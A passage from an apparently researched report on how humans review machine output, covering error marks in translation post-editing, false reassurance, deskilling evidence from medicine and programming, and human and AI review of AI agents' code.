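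Much of the gain came from four corrupted acronyms, which translators without marks almost never changed, though they may look like easy errors. The gain on the other nine errors was 9 to 13 points. The researchers created one error by deleting the negation from "No significant differences were found", which reverses the meaning much as "need not" does in the leaflet. Three of the six translators without marks edited it. Both kinds of software marked it in both languages, but only two of six translators edited it with uncertainty marks and three of six with xCOMET's.

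The uncertainty method's perfect recall on planted errors probably overstates how well it finds real ones. The researchers inserted the errors by hand before calculating the marks, so the wrong words were ones that the translation model had not produced and would have given a low probability. The method has more difficulty finding errors that a model produces itself with high probability.

The last two rows of the table give the average number of major errors of every kind for the three translators in each condition, based on 148 segments that other professionals checked in full. The finished Italian texts contained more major errors with software marks than without any marks. The Dutch results were mixed. One careless or careful translator can change an average of three a lot, so these counts aren't enough to show that marks do harm. Still, they show that a gain on 13 planted errors doesn't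 necessarily carry over to the errors already in the draft.

Marks were also associated with more editing in Italian and less in Dutch. Italian translators changed 5% of the draft's characters without marks and 12% to 16% with them, while Dutch translators changed 14% without marks and 9% to 11% with them. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part. The three Italian translators who worked without marks may also have happened to be light editors, and the three Dutch translators heavy ones.

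### Complete marks and suggested corrections

A later experiment avoided this problem by having every translator work both with and without marks. In *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), eight professionals post-edited eight English–Dutch texts of about 200 words each, from news and biomedicine. Each translator edited two texts without marks, two with marks from xCOMET, and two with marks wherever a language model's rewrite differed from the draft. The last two texts had the same kind of marks as the previous pair, but hovering over a mark also showed the rewrite's wording, which the translator could insert with one click.

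Each text contained two planted errors, such as a false negation or a serious omission. The translators fixed 62.5% of them unaided, 90.6% with either kind of mark and 84.4% with suggested corrections. The paper also gives counts that don't match these percentages. The percentages do fit the design, which gave 32 chances to fix an error in each condition, and correspond to 20, 29, 29 and 27 errors fixed. The 95% confidence interval for 29 out of 32 runs from about 76% to 97%, and the difference between marks and suggestions is two errors, which could easily be chance.

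The 90.6% figure depends on every error being marked. xCOMET had found only 11 of the 16 planted errors and the language model only 10, so the researchers marked the rest by hand because they wanted to test people rather than software. With xCOMET's marks alone, translators might have fixed 90.6% of the 11 marked errors and 62.5% of the 5 unmarked ones, or about 82% overall. Even this estimate assumes they would have read the unmarked text as carefully as before.

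Suggested corrections save typing, but they are a second machine draft and can anchor the reviewer just as the first one does. If the software proposed replacing "need not" with "should not", a reviewer might accept that incomplete edit with one click. The translators in this experiment were selective. They accepted 49% of the suggestions on average, with a range of 27% to 77%, and many of the ones they rejected were matters of taste. Van Tellingen and colleagues did not report how often translators accepted a wrong suggestion.

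### Why the gain is easy to overlook

Van Tellingen and colleagues found that none of the aids improved speed or average quality, even though translators fixed many more planted errors. Both can be true because serious errors are rare. In Sarti's experiment, a gain of 16 percentage points on 13 planted errors means about two more edits per translator. If each edit raised its segment's score by 60 points out of 100, the average over 325 segments would rise by less than half a point. Ordinary differences between translators would hide a gain that small, even though one of the two errors might be a wrong dose.

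Most translators in both experiments also said the marks hadn't helped them find errors. In van Tellingen's experiment, five of the eight said the marks made no difference. A translator who fixes a marked error can't know whether they would have missed it without the mark, and the marks they remember are often the useless ones. Van Tellingen's translators edited only about half of what the software marked, and several found the marks distracting.

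They were much more positive about suggested corrections. Seven of the eight said these helped them find errors, and six thought they worked faster, but measurements showed no gain in speed, and they fixed no more planted errors than with plain marks. They also rated the language model's marks as more accurate than xCOMET's, although xCOMET's more closely matched the changes translators made unaided. Asking reviewers whether an aid helps can tell a manager whether they like using it, which affects whether they keep it switched on, but the manager needs to plant errors to find out whether the aid helps catch them.

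### False reassurance from unmarked text

A reviewer may take unmarked text to be correct. *SpanUQ* warns of this risk with its own marks, since a reader of a partly highlighted text may reasonably infer that the rest has been checked.

Suppose a draft has 20 errors and reviewers catch 62.5% of them unaided, leaving 7.5. If marks cover 65% of the errors and reviewers catch 90% of the marked ones, 1.3 of the 13 marked errors remain. How many of the 7 unmarked errors remain depends on how carefully reviewers read the unmarked text. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for marks that cover only 35% of the errors.

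| Catch rate on unmarked errors | Errors remaining if marks cover 65% | Errors remaining if marks cover 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (as careful as before) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 12.4 |

If the marks cover 65% of the errors, they do more harm than good overall only if reviewers miss nearly all the unmarked errors. If the marks cover 35%, they do more harm than good once the catch rate on unmarked errors falls to just under 48%. The software in both experiments found at least 62% of the planted errors but a much smaller share of what translators actually changed, so the last column may be closer to ordinary work.

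Even where the total falls, errors the software doesn't mark become more likely to reach the reader. At 65% coverage and a 30% catch rate, 4.9 unmarked errors remain, compared with 2.6 if reviewers had stayed as careful as before. If "need not" is among them, fixing the marked errors elsewhere doesn't help the patient.

Nobody has measured this effect well in post-editing, but Sarti's data contain a hint of it. In the social media posts, Dutch translators with marks changed 7% to 11% of the unmarked characters, while those without marks changed 15% to 17%. The translators with marks may have trusted the unmarked text too much, or they may have made fewer stylistic changes, which would be harmless. Italian translators with marks, however, changed more of the unmarked text than those without. xCOMET's marks did not cover one planted addition, which all six translators without marks edited,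 compared with three of the six who had xCOMET's marks. A difference that size on one error could be due to chance.

The most direct test in translation found that marking suspected errors helped reviewers catch unmarked ones, rather than falsely reassuring them. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had professional translators mark errors in English–German translations, either from scratch or starting from GPT-4's marks. Some segments contained an extra error that the researchers had deliberately left unmarked. Translators who started from GPT-4's marks found 71% of these errors, while those who started from scratch found 56%. The translators given GPT-4's marks also became more sceptical of them, accepting 84% just before such an error and 73% just after it.

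This is only partly reassuring, because the extra errors were obvious. In the paper's example, the words "squirrels are never" appear in a sentence about a meeting. Translators can notice that without checking the source, so the test reveals little about fluent mistranslations. In most segments where GPT-4 had marked nothing, the translators added nothing either. Zouhar and colleagues take this as confirmation that GPT-4 misses few errors, but translators who simply trusted the unmarked segments would have produced the same result.

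People also accept marks that are wrong. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators lists of existing error marks to correct, and included fake marks on words that three earlier experts had considered fine. The translators left 12.8% of the fake marks unchanged in Chinese–English texts and 24.8% in English–German ones. One translator left 78.8%. When the list came from software, however, the translators added far more errors than it had contained, so they evidently kept searching the unmarked text. But their whole task was to find errors, while a post-editor also has to rewrite the text, often against a deadline.

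The clearest evidence of false reassurance comes from medicine. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, cite a study by Alberdi and colleagues of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. When the software failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers who used it found the cancer, compared with 46% of those who didn't. If the catch rate on unmarked errors in the translation example fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 62.5% to about 29%. Fewer errors would then remain than without marks if 65% of errors were marked, but about a third more would remain if only 35% were.

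Bernstein and colleagues found a larger effect when a supposed AI system explicitly labelled X-rays as normal. Five radiologists read X-rays that included four lung cancers. Their estimated miss rate for the cancers was 2.7% without AI and 21% to 33% when the AI wrongly labelled them as normal. An explicit label is a stronger signal than a missing mark. Its nearest equivalent in translation is the green mark that led some of the Brazilian students to skip the source.

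### When marking is worth it

Marks are worth having when missed errors are harmful, the software finds most of the serious ones, and reviewers still compare the whole text with the source. Neither experiment with post-editors found that marks slowed people down on average, so even a modest gain on serious errors can justify them. But marks are a poor way to save time, and an organisation that buys marking software and then shortens its deadlines will push reviewers towards reading only the marked words.

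If marks cover a share r of the errors, and reviewers catch a share m of marked errors and u of unmarked ones, marking beats a catch rate of c without marks when

r × m + (1 − r) × u > c

An organisation can measure all four. It should estimate r from serious errors that experts have found in its own earlier drafts, because software may detect invented errors more easily than real ones. To measure u, it has to leave some planted errors unmarked, including some that change the meaning but still read fluently. Van Tellingen and colleagues, by contrast, marked every planted error. As with routing, the organisation should also calculate the result separately for dangerous errors.

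Zouhar and colleagues prefer software that marks too much, because deleting a false mark is quicker than searching for an unmarked error. That reasoning suits people who only mark errors, but a post-editor who acts on a false mark may spoil a correct sentence.

Medical research suggests that showing the marks only after the reviewer has worked through the text without them could reduce false reassurance. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with students who searched mammograms for rare cancers. When the marks always appeared after a first unaided search, the students missed fewer cancers than when the marks were there from the start, without raising more false alarms. When a second look with the marks was optional, they asked for it in only 34% of cases. Kunar also cites eye-tracking evidence that people search less of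 an image if they know that marks will follow, so delaying the marks may not fully solve the problem.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, found that students missed fewer cancers when the software displayed a message only to warn of a possible cancer, and worded the warning in definite terms. This suggests that translation software should mark suspect words and show nothing beside the rest, not even a green tick or "no errors found". None of the translation studies described here tested delaying the marks until after a first edit. A hospital could try this on its leaflets by having translators post-edit each one as usual and then recheck the words that the software still marks. This adds a short second pass but leaves the first reading unaided.

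## Preserving the reviewer's own skill

All the safeguards described so far need a reviewer who understands the source well enough to notice when a draft departs from it. Translators have mostly acquired that ability by translating, which many now do less. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of members of Quebec's professional association. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted from translating from scratch to post-editing.

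People who worry about this shift often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Practising reviewers lose skill. To show this, researchers would have to test the same translators without a draft before and after a long period of post-editing, and compare them with colleagues who had kept translating unaided.
- Newcomers never acquire the skill. This calls for trainees whom researchers assign at random to learn with or without machine drafts, and then test without them.
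- The profession loses the people who have the skill. This takes counts of people entering and leaving over several years, with some indication of how good the leavers were.

Each claim could be true without the others. A veteran may stay sharp through years of post-editing and still retire without a successor.

### What is known about translators

No published study appears to have tested translators' unaided work before and after a long period of post-editing, so the claim that they lose skill rests on opinion. *Pre-task perceptions of MT influence quality and productivity* (Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien, 2024), one of the nearest studies, had 11 professionals post-edit English–Spanish contracts. More post-editing experience was very weakly correlated with more fluent texts (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But all 11 had worked for less than five years, and none translated without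 the machine. Comparisons of students with professionals, such as Daems's, can't show a loss either, because they measure different people at a single point in time.

There is no controlled evidence on newcomers to translation. The students in the catch-rate experiments missed many errors, but they were still learning, and none of those experiments included a group that had trained without machine translation.

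The third claim has more figures behind it, though many of them measure intentions. Of 197 Quebec translators who answered the question, 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI tools and another 17.8% were undecided. Only about 18% of the association's members started the survey, and worried members may have been more likely to take part. Entry-level training may also suffer. Of the 48 respondents who could supervise student placements, 23 were less willing than before or no longer willing to do so, and 7 were more willing. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) calls the reports of translators leaving anecdotal and describes a split market, in which the cheaper work is under threat but demand for excellent translators continues.

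The evidence on enrolment is firmer, but the cause of the decline is less clear. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a report that fewer students are registering for translation programmes in Canada. *The strategic case for languages in UK higher education* (Institute of Translation and Interpreting, 2026) reports that 28 UK universities have closed modern languages degrees since 2014. That count starts before neural machine translation spread and covers language degrees in general, so post-editing can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, employers who need reviewers in ten years will face a shortage.

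### Checking as a skill in its own right

Some translation teachers see less reason for alarm, because checking is a skill people can learn directly. *Evaluative Judgement in Teaching AI-based Translation* (Dogru, 2026) describes an assignment for fourth-year students in Barcelona. Each student translated an English text of about 300 words into Catalan or Spanish without help, then produced four machine versions, two from language models and two from neural machine translation systems. The students scored these with automatic metrics and their own ratings, chose one to post-edit, and explained the choice in a report.

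Dogru rated 16 of the 22 reports as high or medium to high in evaluative judgement, the ability to assess the quality of work and justify the assessment. In about half the cases, the student rejected the version the metrics ranked first. However, Dogru taught the course, set the assignment and rated the reports, and there was no comparison group. The assignment also required students to give reasons, so a well-reasoned report partly shows that a student followed instructions. Dogru did not measure how many errors the students caught. The students first translated the text themselves, which Dogru thinks helped them judge the machine versions, so the assignment gives little support for dropping unaided translation.

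Trainees may also learn from machine drafts. They can pick up an unfamiliar technical term from a good draft, but they can also pick up a mistake. To find out which happens more often, translation researchers would need to have trainees work with drafts and then test them without drafts.

The disagreement is about whether someone can check a translation well without being able to produce it. Most of Yamada's students accepted a mistranslation of "turned to", which suggests that a reviewer needs to understand the source at least as well as a translator would. But people can gain that understanding in ways other than translating, as Minder's subject specialists did. The ability to work out what the source means is therefore probably more worth preserving than the ability to compose a translation quickly.

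### The Polish endoscopists

Medicine has the kind of before-and-after measurement that translation lacks. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compares only examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

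Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

The main objection is that the patients may have changed in ways the adjustment missed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. More than a third of the records lacked a reason for the examination. Even with the software on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before. Fewer adenomas among the later patients could explain this, but so could doctors becoming less careful on all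 days. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, which often happens when a few unusually good months are followed by ordinary ones.

If the fall was real, the doctors may have been paying less attention. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten within months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when working without it.

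Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, propose another reading, skill reallocation. Doctors may practise spotting polyps less because the software does it, and put more effort into other parts of the examination. They argue that this is safe as long as institutions preserve the abilities people need when the software is absent or wrong. For post-editors, those abilities include noticing fluent mistranslations, so they can't safely leave that task to the machine. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers called their study "hypothesis-generating".

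A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before that period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas theirs had stopped, so any effect may fade once people stop using the software.

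The trial doesn't rule out a loss, since its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. The software also hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it.

The results for the seven inexperienced doctors are a test of whether people learn from assistance. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. But three of the seven did few examinations in the last phase. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, the final rate was practically the same as the first, although they had expected the improvement to last.

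### The programmers who learned a new library

The best evidence on newcomers comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic. The 52 participants were programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes for two exercises, and half of them could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding faults in it.

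The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01), which is 15% of the available points, though the paper gives 17%. They finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on the questions about finding faults, which are the most like a reviewer's work. The unaided group learned more even though four of its 26 programmers didn't complete the second exercise, which everyone with the assistant completed. Shen and Tamkin attribute the extra learning to the errors that the unaided programmers ran into and had to resolve themselves.

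Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Twelve programmers who came to rely on it to write or debug their code averaged about 33%. Another twelve, who asked it about concepts or had it explain its code, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the unaided group. But the programmers chose their own approaches, and the more curious ones may have learned more in any case. Anthropic does not claim that the approaches caused the difference in scores.

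The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the exercises, so it can't show whether the gap persists. Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which encouraged them to let the assistant do the work. Payment by the word gives post-editors a similar incentive. The participants were also writing code with help rather than correcting a finished draft. They were learning a single library, so the results may not apply to learning a profession.

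An experiment with logic puzzles supports the same conclusion. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people without AI, let them request its help in a middle phase, and then tested them unaided again. Those who had requested help did worse in the last phase, though they too had chosen whether to ask.

Together, these results are stronger evidence that newcomers miss out on learning than that experienced people lose what they know.

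### Comparing the countermeasures

Regular unaided work takes fairly little extra time. If drafts make translators 66% faster, as at the agency Terribile studied, translating a tenth of the words without a draft adds about 7% to the total time. The client can still use the translation, and the employer learns how many errors its staff make without the machine. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors likewise schedule practice with the software off. However, nobody has shown that such practice preserves skill. The doctors in the Polish study did 47% of their later examinations without the software, so if their skill did decline, even that much unaided work did not prevent it.

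Periodic unaided tests take about an hour per person, plus marking. They don't reverse a decline in skill, but they reveal one that may not show in ordinary work. Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output but differ in the skill they have acquired. Yao followed 10,419 users of a practice site that doesn't restrict AI, and linked them to the entrants of supervised contests that forbid it. The patterns suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it instead of practice. The study was observational, but it gives a reason to trust supervised tests over a portfolio of assisted work.

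Training recruits before they use the tool costs the most per recruit, because a trainee who translates unaided for months produces less than one who post-edits. It also has the best evidence, although that evidence is one short trial with programmers. Dogru's assignment suggests a cheaper version, in which trainees translate a short passage themselves and then compare their work with machine drafts. An employer who can afford only one countermeasure should probably spend the money on trainees, unless nearly all its reviewers are veterans.

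Software might help too. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which makes people reflect on their own thinking, reduced how much thinking they handed over to AI assistants. This finding doesn't establish whether they would also keep more skill over a year.

### A test that an employer could run

A translation company could test its staff on a passage of about 600 words containing 40 difficult points, such as a prohibition, an ambiguous verb or a specialised term. Translators would work without a machine draft, and markers would judge whether they got the meaning of each point right. Unaided translation took six seconds a word in Zouhar's experiment, so the test would last about an hour. Staff would take the test twice, using two versions of similar difficulty, with half the staff taking each version first. The markers shouldn't know which sitting a translation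 comes from.

Supervision is essential when people are supposed to work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and 25% of the no-AI group used it anyway, the second time despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings.

Marking can take less work than it sounds. Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien had three reviewers score the same 50 segments, discuss their disagreements, improve the guidelines and score 50 more. Agreement rose from 0.83 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. One reviewer then scored the rest, and the others checked a random 250 segments partway through.

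A year is a reasonable interval between tests, with an extra test after three months to detect early changes like those the Polish study reported. A comparison group is harder to arrange. If everyone post-edits, the company can randomly assign half the staff to do a fifth of their work unaided, which also tests whether unaided work helps preserve skill. The difference between the groups will then probably be smaller than the full effect of post-editing, because both groups still post-edit.

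With n translators in each group, the smallest extra decline that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(2/n) × √(2p(1 − p)/k + s²)

where p is the average share of points that translators get right, k is the number of points in the test, and s is how much real changes in skill vary from person to person. The table assumes that p is 80% and s is 5 percentage points. The value of s is a guess, which the company can replace after its first round. The multiplier is slightly higher than 2.8 for small groups, and the table allows for that.

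| Translators in each group | 40 points (one hour) | 100 points (two and a half hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| 20 | 9 | 7 |
| 60 | 5 | 4 |

A company with 20 post-editors could therefore detect only a drastic decline, and would do better to share a test with other companies. Testing all 20 as a single group with the shorter test would reveal a fall of about 7 points, but would not show whether post-editing had caused it. One person's score on the shorter test could change by up to about 17 points by chance, so the results are no basis for judging individuals.

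Such a test can easily be too small. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each experience group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. By the standard formula, they needed about 1,370 for an 80% chance, and 688 gave them a roughly even one. Their experienced doctors did more than 1,000 per phase, which made that half of the trial considerably stronger.

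The company should also give the same translators drafts with planted errors at each sitting. If their unaided scores fall while their catch rate stays the same, they may have lost a skill that reviewing doesn't require. If both fall, the company has a reason to pay for more unaided work even though the finished translations still look good.

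## Reviewing code written by AI

Programmers routinely check one another's code before it goes into a product. On GitHub, a widely used site for sharing code, an author submits a proposed change as a pull request. A reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for changes, and someone then merges it into the product or rejects it. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now submit pull requests too. Like post-editors, their reviewers have to decide whether a machine's draft is right.

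### What reviewers can check code against

The German sentence in the medicine leaflet determines what the English should mean, but a request for code usually leaves much more open. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review Python code, parts of which were labelled with the request that someone had supposedly given to an AI system. One request was "Write conversion formula in python for interval celsius to kelvin", which doesn't make clear whether the code should convert temperatures, differences between temperatures, or both. Fourteen participants said they had used the requests. Seven of them checked the code against the request, as a careful post-editor checks a translation against its source, and the other seven read the request only as background. The remaining 18 were in effect reviewing a translation without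 looking at the source.

Translation software lines up a source text with its draft, but nothing lines up a request with the code written to meet it. One requirement may affect several files, and a fault may be that code is missing. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes 163 lines of AI-written code that had passed automated checks and had the developer's approval. A further review found that five common tools were missing from a list of permitted programs. Nothing in the existing lines would have alerted a reviewer to the omission. This is a single case, and the paper promotes the review method that found the fault.

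### What automated tests change

Unlike post-editors, reviewers of code can run the draft. An automated test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. But code can pass its tests and still be wrong, as an example from McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, shows. The request was for a function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's answer, in simplified form, was something like this:

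```python
def open_file(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("Access denied")
    return open(full_path)
```

The code is short and tidy. In tests, the function would correctly open /safedir/report.txt and refuse /etc/passwd. But it would also open /safedir-private/salaries.txt, which is outside the folder, because that path also begins with "/safedir". A reviewer can easily misread the third line as "if the file is not in the folder", just as a post-editor can misread "You need not take these tablets" as a prohibition.

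Reviewers can check code against tests, much as post-editors check a translation against its source text, but tests are far less complete. A test is stricter than any human reader about the case it covers, but unless there is a machine-checked proof, most cases aren't covered. Whoever writes the tests also has to interpret the request, so an AI system that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misreading into both. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers correct an AI-written program that converts numbers to base 7. Eight of them made a correction that passed the supplied tests but failed in a case the tests didn't cover.

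Tests therefore change which errors reach the reviewer. Suppose a change contains 12 faults that appear in ordinary use and 8 that appear only in unusual cases, and a reviewer catches 80% of the ordinary ones and 40% of the unusual ones. Without tests, the reviewer catches 64% of the faults and 7.2 remain. If tests remove all 12 ordinary faults first, the reviewer's catch rate falls to 40%, but only 4.8 faults remain. Yamada's neural draft showed the same combination of a lower catch rate and a better final product.

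In this example the tests remove 12 faults but reduce the number remaining by only 2.4, because the reviewer would have caught most of the 12 anyway. If passing tests also made the reviewer relax, and the catch rate on the unusual faults fell to 10%, then 7.2 faults would remain and the benefit would be gone. An eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, cited by Khojah and colleagues, gives some reason to worry about this. Reviewers who believed that a machine had written a change looked less at the code and more at the tests.

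### How much AI-written code people review

Translation agencies normally pay someone to read each draft they send for post-editing, but many AI-written code changes may have no human reader. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review and another 22.7% had comments only from AI reviewers. People took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

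This doesn't mean that people neglect code because a machine wrote it. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of those by agents and 30.8% of those by humans. Their comments differed, though, and about a quarter of those on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something. Without these and other commands to software, Duma's counts come to 0.43 human comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one, including remarks as brief as "looks good to me".

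A missing comment is also weak evidence that nobody reviewed the code, because a reviewer can read everything and approve it without commenting. The figures depend heavily on what researchers count. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) uses the same data collection but includes only closed pull requests in more popular projects. It found no human comment on just 1,249 of 11,048, or 11%. Rejection doesn't prove careful reading either. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research in which people merged larger agent changes less often and most rejected ones had no comment on a specific line.

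Human review of agents' code may be increasing. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of the agent pull requests that people merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the 14% usual for human work. But in 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human ones, the only person who examined the code was the one who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that person counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. An organisation that logs its reviews should therefore record who requested the code as well as who approved it.

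### Attention over months of reviewing

Research on post-editing offers little evidence of how reviewers change over months, but research on code review offers some. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who wrote 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests over seven months in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

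Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers who have approved many sound changes stop looking hard. They point out that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But someone who approves a change has less to comment on, so that correlation would appear even if everyone read as carefully as before. The agents also received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. Some reviewers had presumably requested the code themselves and may have become better at instructing the agents. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the rise in approval rates persists after allowing for the date and the size of the change, but it analyses the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

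Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict between this result and their own finding that unreviewed merges became rarer. Both could be true, because people may have started reviewing more of the agents' changes but scrutinizing each one less. Neither study counted the faults that got through. The logs are consistent with the worry that reviewers stop expecting errors when errors are rare, but confirming it would require measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch.

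A warning that AI wrote the code seems to make people look at it longer within a single session. Human programmers wrote all the code in Khojah's experiment, but the same passages were labelled as AI-written for some participants and unlabelled for others. Participants spent up to 60% longer on labelled passages, or about 15 extra seconds on a passage of 25 lines. The length of their eye movements didn't change, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that they read no more thoroughly. This measure is rough because someone who reads a line twice may understand it better without moving their eyes differently. The researchers planted faults in the code but didn't record how many the participants found, so whether the extra time helped is unknown.

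### Anchoring by an automated review

An AI system can also review code, and its comments may anchor the human reviewer. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) with 29 developers and 12 short human-written programs containing 48 planted faults. The developers started some reviews from scratch and some from a review by GPT-4. For others, the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted fault and passed it off as automated.

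| | No review supplied | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults named in the supplied review (average) | none | 42% | 100% |
| Planted faults in the developer's final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines that developers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review found no more planted faults than those who worked alone, and they concentrated on the lines it had commented on. Developers working alone found about half of all the faults, and GPT-4's review had already named 42%. A rough calculation suggests that developers using the review found only 14% of the faults it had missed if they kept every planted fault it named, or 22% if they kept 89% of them, the share of its points that they kept in general. The missed faults may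 have been harder for people too, but the drop resembles the one among mammogram readers when software failed to mark a cancer.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is long obsolete. It was also small, and under its statistical model, GPT-4's review could have lowered the share of faults found from 50% to about 33%, raised it to about 66%, or had any effect in between. Only about 14 of the 48 faults affected what the programs did. The others, such as duplicated code and misleading documentation, are closer to fluency errors than to accuracy errors.

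A follow-up, *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), compared human reviewers' comments with those of a later version of GPT-4. The model's comments covered only 10% of the points that people had raised, but about 40% of its additional points were meaningful. A reviewer who just adopts such a model's list therefore misses most of what a person would have noticed, though the list could be a valuable addition to the reviewer's own.

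### Marking suspect code

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effect of marking parts of the code in three short programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model. Each programmer corrected one program without marks, one with marks on code to which the model had given a low probability, and one with marks on code that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed.

The low-probability marks didn't help. Many fell on correct code, such as the name of a new variable, where the model had several good options. Programmers took an average of 8.6 minutes with marks based on earlier edits, 9.6 with low-probability marks and 9.3 without marks. Only the difference between the two kinds of marks was significant, and a ten-minute limit cut many attempts short. The corrected programs passed 50% of the tests with edit-based marks and 38% without marks, but this difference could be due to chance.

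Uncertainty marks did help with the planted errors in Sarti's translation experiment, but Codex itself had made the errors in the code. The two experiments also measured uncertainty differently, though the kind of error probably matters more. The result for code supports the suspicion that such marks are a poor guide to a model's own mistakes.

There was no clear sign that the marks falsely reassured programmers about the unmarked code. With edit-based marks, programmers changed about 13% of the unmarked code. Without any marks, they changed 21% of all the code, but that figure includes the places that most needed changing. The published averages imply that they changed about 13% of the rest.

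### AI critics

An AI critic explains possible errors instead of highlighting them. McAleese and colleagues tested one, OpenAI's CriticGPT, on code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle faults and to check that an AI critic missed each one at least some of the time. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of these faults than contractors who reviewed the code, although these reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

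In a further test, some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments when reviewing ChatGPT code in which people had already found faults. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's own, but with fewer invented faults. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they mainly filtered out false alarms. Tufano's developers similarly kept mostly to the list they were given. The code samples were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not test faults spread over many lines or files.

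Newer AI critics are tested on harder material and still miss many defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests AI reviewers on 584 known defects in pull requests, and the best systems found about a third of them. 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. A manager who judged it by its comments alone would not see how much it missed. At least one of the tested systems used GPT-5.2, which newer models have surpassed, so current critics may well do better.

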